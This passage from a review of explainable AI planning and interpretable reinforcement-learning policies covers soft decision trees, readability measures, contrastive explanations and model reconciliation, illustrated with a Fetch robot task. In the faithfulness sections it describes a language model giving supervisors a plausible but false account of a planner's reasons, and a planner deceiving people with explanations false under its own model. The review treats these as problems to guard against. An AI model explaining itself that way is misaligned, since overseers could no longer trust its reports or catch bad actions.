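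Ringer and Tokic warn that some rarely visited branches are crucial, so they check the reward after every cut. But if an emergency never came up in the test runs, the average reward could hardly show that the branch for handling it was gone. Their method records every edit, so a reviewer can at least see which branches were removed.

### Training a tree directly

Engineers can avoid copying by training the tree itself on the task. The usual way to train a network is to adjust each number slightly in whichever direction increases the reward. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because a slight change to a threshold such as "is the pole leaning more than 5 degrees?" usually leaves every action the same, so there is no way to tell which direction is better.

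Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by making the questions soft. Each node computes a number between 0 and 1:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of inputs, β gives each input a weight, φ is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes around the threshold. If μ is 0.7, 70 per cent of the tree's answer comes from one branch and 30 per cent from the other. A slight change to the threshold now changes the answer only slightly, so ordinary training works.

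The soft tree is not much easier to read than a network, because every node mixes all the inputs and every branch contributes to the answer. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training. Each node keeps only the input with the largest weight and gives a plain yes or no, and each leaf keeps a single action. For comparison, they also fitted ordinary trees to the recorded actions of their best agents. The rewards were as follows, with higher numbers being better:

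| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar landing | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| Small battle in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Silva and colleagues report that their approach equals or outperforms a neural network on all four tasks, but this holds only for the soft trees. The hardened trees, which people can read, matched the network at balancing the pole and did much better at tracking fires, but they performed very poorly on the lunar lander task.

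Copying can work better than the last column suggests. Ringer and Tokic's copied tree scored 488 on the pole-balancing task, probably because they used many recorded actions and allowed a very large tree. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained an ordinary tree without softening it first and found the results competitive with imitation.

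### Trees and networks in front of people

Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out by hand what a policy for the pole-balancing task would do. Each person traced five situations through a tree, a list of rules and a network. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easy, but people were still significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable and easier to interpret. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

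This is direct evidence about simulatability, and it favours trees. But the researchers report times and ratings, not how often people got the action right. The trees were also small, and people traced one situation at a time, which is the easier kind of task.

Being able to read a policy may not help someone work alongside it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played with a computer-controlled partner in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In some groups, the partner followed a decision tree that the players could see between rounds. Another group had the same partner but never saw its tree.

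Seeing the tree made no measurable difference to the score. The trees had only two or three leaves, so their size is unlikely to explain this. Perhaps players could learn what such small trees showed just by watching. With ten people in each group, the study could also only have detected a large effect.

Another group could edit the tree between rounds, and in the larger kitchen these players scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it. Players who already knew decision trees well also improved more over the rounds in that kitchen.

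People scored significantly higher with partners that ran on a network than with partners that ran on a visible but uneditable tree. But the networks were already stronger when paired with simulated partners, scoring 403 in one kitchen and 295 in the other, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree, so the result doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Paleja and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of training readable policies. A simple handwritten strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408 in the larger kitchen and beat every learned partner.

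### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use measures they can compute instead. Kohler and colleagues used running time and program size. The tree did well in Pong, but in lunar landing a small network offered the best balance of simplicity and reward, and no type of policy was best across tasks. The number of inputs that describe a state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

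A policy that they print in full shows what such measures can miss. It drives a car whose engine is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. The program computes three sums from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, and takes the action with the largest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car rolling left at a velocity of −0.02 has sums of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. At a velocity of 0.02 the sums are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The policy pushes in whichever direction the car is already rolling, which makes the car swing higher each time. Anyone with a calculator can find the next action within a minute, but a reader can't see this strategy in the sums and has to try several cases to discover it. The policy's running time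 and size don't measure that effort.

In the temporal-logic experiments, too, neither the number of symbols in a specification nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted people's mistakes. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols in Siu and colleagues' study and between 43 and 97 in Hurley and colleagues'. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications, which a wider range of complexity might have made clearer. Ringer and Tokic, who count a tree's leaves, accept that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its questions are about things people understand, and they call for user studies to check their measure.

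Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. One model explains a program in plain English, and another tries to rewrite the program from the explanation alone. A third checks that the explanation doesn't simply restate the code. The score is based on the best of five attempts and measures how closely the rewritten program behaves like the original.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on ten ordinary C programs and, for the same problems, on winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4's explanations were good enough to rebuild all of the ordinary programs but none of the contest winners. For twenty MicroRTS policies, the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94 per cent of the time. Adding ten useless lines to each policy lowered this to 87 per cent, and adding 23 lowered it to 73 per cent, no better than a different policy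 picked at random.

The score therefore falls when someone deliberately makes a program harder to read, but the test did not include human readers. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may have more information about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual programming language than its users. The score also depends on the model used, since one stronger than GPT-4 might rebuild the contest winners too, even though people would find them no easier to read.

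In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) argue for measures that don't depend on users, because user studies reflect the needs of one audience and are hard to compare. They learn logical rules from an agent's behaviour and calculate how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. They also measure how much the rules change during training. An engineer could use these measures to find out that the rules describe a robot's turning well and its braking badly, but would still have to ask supervisors to find out whether they understand the rules.

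## What an explanation of an action must contain

A supervisor can know every rule an agent follows and still not know why it took a particular action, just as the rules of chess don't explain a particular move. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications to find out what people accept as an explanation. Miller thought that AI researchers relied too much on their own intuitions, since the experts who understand a system best are poor judges of what helps everyone else.

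### The alternative that the questioner has in mind

People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative, or foil, unsaid. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. But if the questioner wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, that answer doesn't explain her choice, because being hot is a reason to do either.

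An explanation of the Fetch robot's plan can also fail if it doesn't address the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Suppose someone asks why the robot tucked its arm and is told that it has to lower its torso before it drives. This is a reasonable answer if the questioner expected it to drive off with its torso up. But if they expected it to crouch, the answer doesn't explain why it tucked its arm instead, because crouching lowers the torso too. They need to be told that crouching would have left the arm out.

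The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. The rule makes explanations shorter. An explanation of why a program labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention that the animal has six legs. A full account of the label would also have to cover the animal's eyes, wings and lack of a sting.

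Not everyone agrees that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones only when something surprises them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched three plans being carried out. They classed 151, or 90 per cent, as contrastive. However, in 75 of those, people asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", and a foil that broad hardly narrows the answer. Only the other 76, a little under half of all the questions, had a more specific foil.

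### A few causes, chosen for the listener

Even a small event has too many causes to list. Miller mentions a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, whose causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes. People pick one or two causes, and they tend to choose unusual ones. For example, they attribute the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* to faulty seals rather than oxygen in the atmosphere. Both were necessary, but listeners already know that every shuttle launches through oxygen.

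A list of every causal link in a long plan fails as an explanation, even if each link is correct. Miller calls producing such a list causal attribution, and considers it the easier part of explaining an action.

Statistics also tend to be poor explanations. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. A learning agent's Q-values have the same weakness, because they rank actions without giving causes.

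Some evidence suggests that explanations can be too short. In an experiment that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, though they took more effort. Accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. So a short answer works best if the listener can ask for more.

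What to leave out depends on what the listener already believes. People more readily accept explanations that agree with their beliefs, and they like a single cause that accounts for everything. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people tended to attribute a patient's symptoms to one disease even when given figures showing that two diseases were more likely, though the figures weakened this tendency. An explainer who only wants agreement can exploit both habits. If the listener's belief is wrong, as when Fetch's user thinks that tucking doesn't lower the torso, an honest explainer has to correct it.

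Miller warns that an agent that explains every decision unprompted will become a distraction, because people need fewer explanations as they get to know the agent.

### Later steps and the goal

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to why an agent took an action. That is true of every useful step in a plan, but the questioner wants information that the system has and they lack. A good answer names the later step that depends on the action.

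That step can be hours away. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, when nothing seemed to require it. The reversal was for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network, so the planner had to make the change while the load was light.

Whether an explanation should mention the goal or a precondition depends partly on whether the action succeeded. In studies that Miller reviews, people thought "Fred was hungry" explained his trip to a restaurant better than "Fred had money in his pocket". When an action fails, the precondition becomes more important, so "he didn't have enough money" explains well why Fred got no coffee. By the same logic, people want to know what the tuck was for if they see Fetch deliver the block, and which condition was not met if they find the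 block on the floor.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A made-up story could meet all of these requirements by addressing the right foil, mentioning one cause, agreeing with what the listener believes and leading neatly to the goal. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning. Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce similar explanations, but nothing guarantees that they match how the system reached its decision.

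A reason can be correct and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task.

In Fetch's plan, the robot picks up the block and then tucks its arm. The faithful explanation is that the planning model contains no reason for this order. In the model, picking up requires only that the robot is next to the block and its hand is empty, so the robot could also tuck first and then pick up the block, at the same cost of 4. The planner returned one of two plans with equal cost, perhaps because of the order in which it tried the actions. Almost anyone would explain the order by saying that the robot needs its arm free to reach the block. That is an excellent reason, but it would not be a faithful explanation of this plan because the model doesn't include that requirement.

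Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Miller suggests that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that being convincing is a goal of the explainer, not a quality of the explanation, and that pursuing it is an ethical issue. For supervision the second view is surely right, because a supervisor needs to catch bad actions, and a method for producing convincing explanations would produce them for bad actions too.

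### Explaining, justifying and predicting

Explaining an action means reporting what produced it, while justifying it means showing that it was a good choice, whatever produced it. Predicting an action means knowing in advance what the agent will do, which may require only familiarity with its past behavior. Someone who has watched Fetch for a week can predict that it will tuck its arm before driving without knowing why.

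The three differ when a plan succeeds by luck. Suppose an engineer forgot to make a tucked arm and a lowered torso preconditions for moving. The planner returns a three-step plan that doesn't include tucking the arm, the floor happens to be smooth, and the robot delivers the block with its arm sticking out.

The faithful explanation is that nothing in the model required a tuck. This doesn't justify the plan, because the robot could easily have fallen over. The smooth floor explains why the plan worked but not why the planner chose it. Miller describes a similar distinction, drawn by the psychologist Bertram Malle, between a person's reasons for acting and the factors that enabled the action to succeed. A reviewer who hears only about the floor may approve the same plan for a sloping one. Hearing about the missing preconditions lets the reviewer predict that the robot will drive the same way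 there, and fix the model first.

With the correct model again, suppose a language model answers questions for the planner. When the supervisor asks why the robot tucked its arm after picking up the block, the language model writes that the arm had to be free. This is a good justification, because reaching with a folded arm would be a mistake, but it is false as an explanation. It leads the supervisor to expect, wrongly, that the robot will never tuck its arm before reaching for something. If an engineer reorders the list of actions, the planner may return the other plan, and the robot will reach for the block with its arm folded.

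A simple way to check a planner's stated reason is to delete it from the model and plan again. Without the two preconditions for moving, an optimal planner leaves out the tuck, so they were the reason for it. The need for a free arm can't be deleted because it was never in the model. The reasons a language model gives for its own actions are much harder to check.

### Six questions for a planner

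Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planner's users might ask, and consider what would count as an answer to each.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible or, if that is obvious, a comparison with what the questioner would have done |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in the alternative, or proof that it is no better |
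| Why is your way more efficient, safer or cheaper? | A comparison by the measure the questioner cares about, or the fact that the planner used a different one |
| Why can't you do that? | A precondition that doesn't hold, or proof that the action would put the goal out of reach |
| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the plan relied on and that has turned out to be false |
| Why don't I need to replan? | The reason why a surprising event doesn't affect the rest of the plan, or why it was to be expected |

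They illustrate the fifth question with an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour. Software collects the facts that the plan relies on and raises an alarm if one of them changes. At time 215 the vehicle discovered that it couldn't get from one point on its route to another. It wasn't due to make that trip until time 401, but the alarm already identified both the broken connection and the step that would fail. This explains why the old plan had to be abandoned. Baier and colleagues still list explaining an agent's change of plan as an open question.

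The questions also change as people gain experience. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling, in which users first asked about the model as a whole to check that it was right. Once they trusted it, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them.

### Answering a question by planning again

Planners can answer many contrastive questions by working out what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) and Krarup and colleagues use the following procedure:

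1. Turn the question into a constraint. "Why is this action in the plan?" becomes "find a plan without it".
2. Add the constraint to the planning model.
3. Run the planner again.
4. Compare the new plan with the original.

The second step needs no change to the planner, only an extra fact. To forbid tucking, an engineer adds the fact "never tucked" to both the start and the goal, and makes the tuck action delete it. Any plan with a tuck now misses the goal. To force a crouch into the plan, the engineer adds "has crouched" to the goal and lets only the crouch action make it true. If every action costs 1, Fetch's planner gives these results:

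| Question | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why tuck at all? | No tuck | No plan exists |
| Why not crouch? | At least one crouch | Cost rises from 4 to 5 |
| Why tuck after picking up the block and not before? | Tuck first | Cost stays at 4 |

The second result shows that a crouch would only add a step. The third shows that the order was arbitrary, which the plausible story about the free arm would have hidden.

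*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that this is the right kind of answer because a comparison can show that the planner's choice is at least as good as the user's own. Retelling the algorithm or giving the planner's heuristic estimates wouldn't help the user much. In the terms used above, the comparison is a justification. It is also useful when it fails to justify the planner's choice. Many planners don't guarantee the best plan, so the user's suggestion may turn out to be better, and the user can then adopt it.

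But the comparison doesn't always reveal the reason. Krarup and colleagues use a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, prepare shelves and deliver pallets. In the original plan, which takes 20 time units, Tom finishes its work at shelf 1 and then drives to shelf 2 for no apparent purpose. If the user forbids this trip, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.5 units. The trip saves time because Jerry can't get in to deliver a pallet until Tom leaves shelf 1. The user has to work this out by comparing two schedules of about a dozen steps each.

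Fox and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with two planetary rovers. They asked why the first rover, and not the second, took a rock sample. In the plan where the first rover didn't take the sample, the second rover did all the work and the mission took 63 time units instead of 53. They then asked why the second rover did everything, and required the first rover to do something. The planner added a pointless drive. The researchers found the real reason by studying the problem themselves. The first rover couldn't reach the soil site and didn't carry the right camera, so the rock sample was the only job it could do. Miller complains that such methods take contrastive questions but don't give contrastive explanations, because they leave the user to find the difference that matters.

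A planner can also satisfy a constraint without serving its purpose. To answer the question of why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the warehouse planner generated a plan in which Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to a goal. In the new plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. This took 29 time units and still didn't show whether preparing the shelf could ever be worthwhile.

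Follow-up questions help with all of these problems because users can add constraints one at a time until the explanation satisfies them. The method works only if the user and planner share a vocabulary. For example, a user can't turn a question about balance into a constraint if the planner's model includes no term for balance.

### When no plan exists

"No plan exists" is a poor answer to someone asking why the robot tucked its arm, and Krarup and colleagues leave open how to explain why there is none. The answer may also be false, because a planner can fail by running out of time or memory. Fetch's task has only 24 states (two places for the robot, three for the block, and two positions each for the arm and the torso), so a program can check them all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) deals with tasks that mix discrete actions with continuous change, such as a rising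 water level. No general method can determine whether such a task has a plan, so Sarwar uses a separate analysis to prove that no plan exists within certain bounds.

The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes two ways to explain why a task is impossible. One is to find a small change that would make the task possible. Planning researchers call such a change an excuse. For example, when Fetch is forbidden to tuck its arm, it could still deliver the block if the arm had been tucked from the start. The other is to simplify the task until the obstacle is obvious. Without the block and the torso, the task involves only a robot that can't move until its arm is tucked and has no permitted way to tuck it.

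### Why can't I have both?

Sometimes no plan can achieve all of a user's goals because the goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to their sports match in one afternoon. The parent can't do all three because dinner and the match are both in the evening.

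Two definitions make it possible to say exactly what is wrong and how to put it right:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if any one of them is dropped.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, although removing only some of them would not be enough.

Here the only minimal unsolvable subset is {dinner, match}. The full list of three is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal, because dinner and the match still conflict without the shopping. There are two minimal correction sets, {dinner} and {match}, since giving up either one makes the rest solvable.

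Unsolvable subsets show why the user can't have everything they asked for, and correction sets show what they would have to give up. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate such questions and answers, and have tried the system with people who have no training in planning.

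A program can compute one kind of set from the other, because a correction set must contain at least one goal from every unsolvable subset. Suppose the shops are open only during the match, so {shopping, match} is a second conflict. Giving up dinner alone no longer works, so the parent must give up either the match, which resolves both conflicts, or both dinner and shopping. The number of sets of either kind can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the program also has to choose which ones to show.

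The same definitions apply to Fetch if "never tuck" counts as a goal. Together with "block at location 2", it forms a minimal unsolvable subset because the robot can achieve either goal alone but not both. It can deliver the block if it may tuck its arm, and it can avoid tucking by standing still. The supervisor can see from the subset which two goals conflict, but may still have to ask why. The subset doesn't include the fact that the robot must tuck its arm before moving, just as {dinner, match} doesn't include the evening.

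## Explaining a plan by correcting the supervisor's picture of the task

Replanning under a constraint and listing conflicting goals both draw their answers from the planner's own model, so they work best when the supervisor has the same model in mind, which is often not the case. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that the Fetch robot must tuck its arm before driving can see a three-step way to deliver the block, and will wonder why the robot takes four steps. Chakraborti and colleagues compare an explanation that ignores this difference to a soliloquy. They propose model reconciliation, in which a program finds and corrects the supervisor's beliefs that make the plan look wrong.

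### Two models of one robot

The method needs two descriptions of the task in the same planning language. R is the robot's own model, and H is what the supervisor believes the robot's model to be. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a program can't in general learn H by watching the supervisor do the task herself, because H describes her beliefs about the robot.

In the Fetch example, H lacks three statements that are in R:

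- Moving requires the hand to be tucked.
- Moving requires the robot to be crouched.
- Tucking also makes the robot crouch.

If every action has a cost of 1, the supervisor expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, for a total cost of 3.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, R, because C(π, R) = C\*(R) = 4. In the supervisor's model, H, the plan still works and costs 4, but C\*(H) = 3, so the tuck looks unnecessary.

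An explanation is a set of corrections E, and H + E is the supervisor's model after she has accepted them. Each correction adds one missing statement or removes one false one. It can concern an action's preconditions, effects or cost, the starting state, or the goal. The explanation is complete if

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

After a complete explanation, the supervisor can't use her corrected model to find a better plan than the robot's. Such an explanation is contrastive even without a stated foil, because it covers every alternative she could come up with.

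Every correction must also agree with R. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could deceive people with explanations that are false according to its own model. For example, a program could falsely tell the supervisor that the robot's arm blocks its camera unless the arm is tucked. She would then think the plan was optimal, but for the wrong reason.

### When one correction is not enough

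For Fetch, one correction is a complete explanation. Once the supervisor learns that the robot can move only with its hand tucked, her three-step plan no longer works, and the robot's plan becomes the best she can find.

Suppose she later reads in the manual that the robot must also be crouched before it moves. She still believes that tucking leaves the torso where it was, so the robot's plan now looks impossible to her, and she expects a five-step plan with both a tuck and a crouch. The explanation no longer works, even though everything she has learned is true.

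An explanation is monotonic if this can't happen, which means that the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the supervisor learns about next. There are only three differences here, so it is possible to check every combination:

| Knows that moving needs a tucked hand | Knows that moving needs a crouch | Knows that tucking also crouches | Cheapest plan she can find | How the robot's plan looks |
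|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3 | one step too long |
| yes | no | no | 4 | optimal |
| no | yes | no | 4 | impossible |
| no | no | yes | 3 | one step too long |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | impossible |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | optimal |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | optimal |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | optimal |

Adding "tucking also crouches" to the original correction makes the explanation monotonic. If the supervisor later learns that moving requires a crouch, she can see that the tuck already meets that requirement.

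Chakraborti and colleagues give another monotonic pair of corrections: moving requires a crouch, and tucking also makes the robot crouch. A supervisor who knows only these two facts would find that a plan that crouches instead of tucking also costs 4. She would accept that no plan costs less than the robot's, but she still couldn't say why the robot tucks rather than crouches. The formal definition doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, although only the pair that mentions the tucked hand answers her question.

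### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues also want explanations to be concise, meaning that they contain few corrections, and easy for the planner to compute. These aims conflict, so they define four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it includes | Corrections for Fetch | Always complete? | Always monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | 3 | no | no |
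| Model patch | Every difference | 3 | yes | yes |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | 1 | yes | no |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that also keep it optimal whatever the supervisor learns next | 2 | yes | yes |

A plan patch may leave out the one correction that matters. Suppose the supervisor also believes that Fetch can toss the block to location 2. She would then expect the robot to pick up the block and toss it, for a cost of 2. Because tossing isn't in the robot's plan, a plan patch would correct her beliefs about moving and tucking but not her belief about tossing.

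A model patch has no such gap, but it can be far too long. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their methods on standard planning problems, using "human" models made by deleting random preconditions and effects. In block-stacking and planetary-rover problems, the two models differed in ten places, and one to three corrections were enough for a complete explanation. In package-delivery problems, the models differed in five places and a complete explanation needed four or five corrections, so little could be left out.

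Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving out true facts by noting that doctors give patients less detail than they give colleagues. But a patient may hear only one diagnosis, while a supervisor sees many plans from the same robot. In a later paper, they warn that a minimally complete explanation of one plan can make an earlier plan look wrong again. The second correction is probably worth giving to someone who works with Fetch every day.

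### Searching through possible models

A planner searches through states of the world, and model reconciliation searches through versions of the supervisor's model. To find a minimally complete explanation, the program does the following:

1. Start with H and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and run a planner on it.
3. If no plan in that model is cheaper than the robot's plan, return the corrections.
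4. Otherwise, make new models by adding each remaining correction separately, and go back to step 2.

With Fetch, the program first tests H, where it finds the three-step plan. It then tests up to three models, each with one correction, and stops when it reaches "moving requires the hand to be tucked". Because it tries smaller sets of corrections first, no shorter complete explanation exists. To save time, it prioritizes corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the best rival plan.

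The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with R and removes statements, looking for the largest set that the supervisor doesn't need to know. Removing "tucking also crouches" makes the plan look impossible, so the program never tries removing a larger set that includes it. The program can remove either of the two preconditions for moving, but not both. The explanation is whatever the program can't remove, which here is two corrections.

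Ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. In the block-stacking problems, ruling out larger sets in this way left the program only 32 to 128 of these models to examine. Each test can still be slow, because it requires finding an optimal plan. On one problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tried replacing the test in step 3 with checks that need less computation. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model, and every step must supply something that a later step or the goal needs. The corrections must also either lower the cost of the robot's plan or make the plan that the supervisor expected fail. On two delivery problems, this version returned three corrections in 36 seconds, whereas the exact search took nearly 100 seconds and returned five. Since five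 was the minimum, the quicker explanations were incomplete.

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, find explanations much faster by writing both models as logical formulas. For Fetch, the claim to explain becomes "no plan with fewer than four steps reaches the goal", which follows from the robot's formulas but not from the supervisor's. The program looks for the smallest addition to the supervisor's formulas that makes the claim follow, and checks separately that the robot's plan works.

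The program proposes a set of corrections and checks whether a shorter plan would still seem valid to the supervisor. If one would, the program finds the omitted corrections that would rule it out, and every later proposal must include at least one of them. The three-step plan still seems valid after the supervisor learns that tucking also involves crouching, so an explanation has to include at least one of the two preconditions for moving. Conflicts between goals are related to the ways of resolving them in the same way.

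In one test, Vasileiou and colleagues removed several preconditions and effects from every action in the human model. The earlier program solved none of the twelve problems within 25 minutes, while theirs solved each in 0.2 to 137 seconds. But their program was slower on one block-stacking problem with fewer differences between the models, taking 125 seconds when the earlier program took less than 10. Their method also works outside planning, on any problem that can be written as logical constraints.

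### Doing what the supervisor expects

An agent can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the supervisor, which is called explicable planning. The plan must work in the agent's model, R, and its cost in the supervisor's model, H, should be as close as possible to C\*(H), the cost of an optimal plan in H.

The Fetch robot shows the limits of this approach. The supervisor expects it to drive without tucking its arm, but driving with the arm untucked could make it topple over. Even the least surprising plan that works includes the tuck, so the supervisor needs an explanation.

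Sometimes the agent does have a choice. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot in a damaged building, with a supervisor outside whose map dates from before the disaster. The map shows her preferred route as open, although it is now blocked. It also shows a corridor on the robot's best route as closed, although it is clear. The robot can take its best route if the supervisor receives both corrections. It can also clear a path through some rubble that is on both maps, which costs more but requires only one correction, namely that her preferred route is blocked. They call a compromise of this kind a balanced plan, and choose it by minimising

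α · (cost of the plan) + β · (cost of the explanation) + γ · (penalty for whatever still looks wrong)

The weights α, β and γ depend on the situation. For example, β should be high if the radio link is poor or the supervisor is busy.

The planner can also treat each message as an action with its own cost and decide when to send it. Some messages then become unnecessary. If the supervisor watches the robot drive along a corridor that her map shows as closed, she can see for herself that it is open.

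Acting as the supervisor expects can lengthen the robot's route, and it also leaves her mistaken beliefs uncorrected. If the robot avoids a corridor that she wrongly thinks is closed, without telling her it is open, she may later send a rescue team the long way round. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats the human purely as an observer, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out such decisions by the supervisor.

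### The 2018 experiments

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people for the first time, using the rescue scenario. The two models differed only in the map.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and each explained 12 plans. For each plan, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated one. Twelve students only had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people in this experiment did naturally produce minimally complete explanations, but mainly when asked to be brief.

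The students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added other notes, such as a comparison of the plan's cost with a particular alternative's. Some left out corrections that the teammate would work out after seeing the robot get through. The researchers excluded five other people who had misunderstood the instructions.

In the second experiment, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the supervisor in a game with 12 maps. They saw the robot's plan on an outdated map and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

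People who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer, but no control group judged the same plans without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. When the explanation was a model patch or minimally complete, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who trusted the robot without using the explanation would also have got it right.

Responses to the plan patches are better evidence that participants were reasoning about the explanations. On a few maps, a better route than the robot's still appeared open after the patch corrected the map, and participants tended to notice that the explanation hadn't shown the plan to be optimal. The plan was in fact optimal, so participants who reasoned carefully from an incomplete explanation reached the wrong conclusion about it.

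Not everyone saw the robot's best plan every time. On some maps, participants could get a balanced plan or the plan that was optimal on their own map. The averages show what each choice cost:

| Plan | Average cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected by the human | 16 | none |

The plan people expected cost the robot almost three times as much as its best plan. If each correction adds β to the plan's cost, the average totals are 5.5 + 2.5β for the best plan with a full explanation, 8.5 + β for the balanced plan, and 16 for the expected plan. On these averages, the robot should explain its best plan fully if β is below 2, choose the balanced plan if β is between 2 and 7.5, and act as expected only if β is above 7.5. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different numbers of trials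 on different maps.

People asked for explanations much less often when the plan matched their map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Balanced plans prompted about as many requests as the robot's best plans, which makes sense because both looked wrong until the corrections arrived. Most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. The participants were few and all young adults, so it is unclear whether professional rescue commanders would respond the same way.

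### Supervisors who don't plan optimally

The requests for explanations of expected plans point to a weakness in the theory. A complete explanation guarantees that no better plan exists in the supervisor's corrected model, but the theory relies on her being able to work this out. Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assume that people can plan as well as the planner. They attribute the extra requests in the game partly to caution, which the scoring rewarded, and partly to people not being optimal planners.

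The assumption does little harm with Fetch, because there are only a few plans to compare. In a building with dozens of corridors, a supervisor may receive every correction she needs and still not see that the robot's route is the shortest. She may also overlook a shorter route that her mistaken beliefs allow, and then a correction that rules it out doesn't help her.

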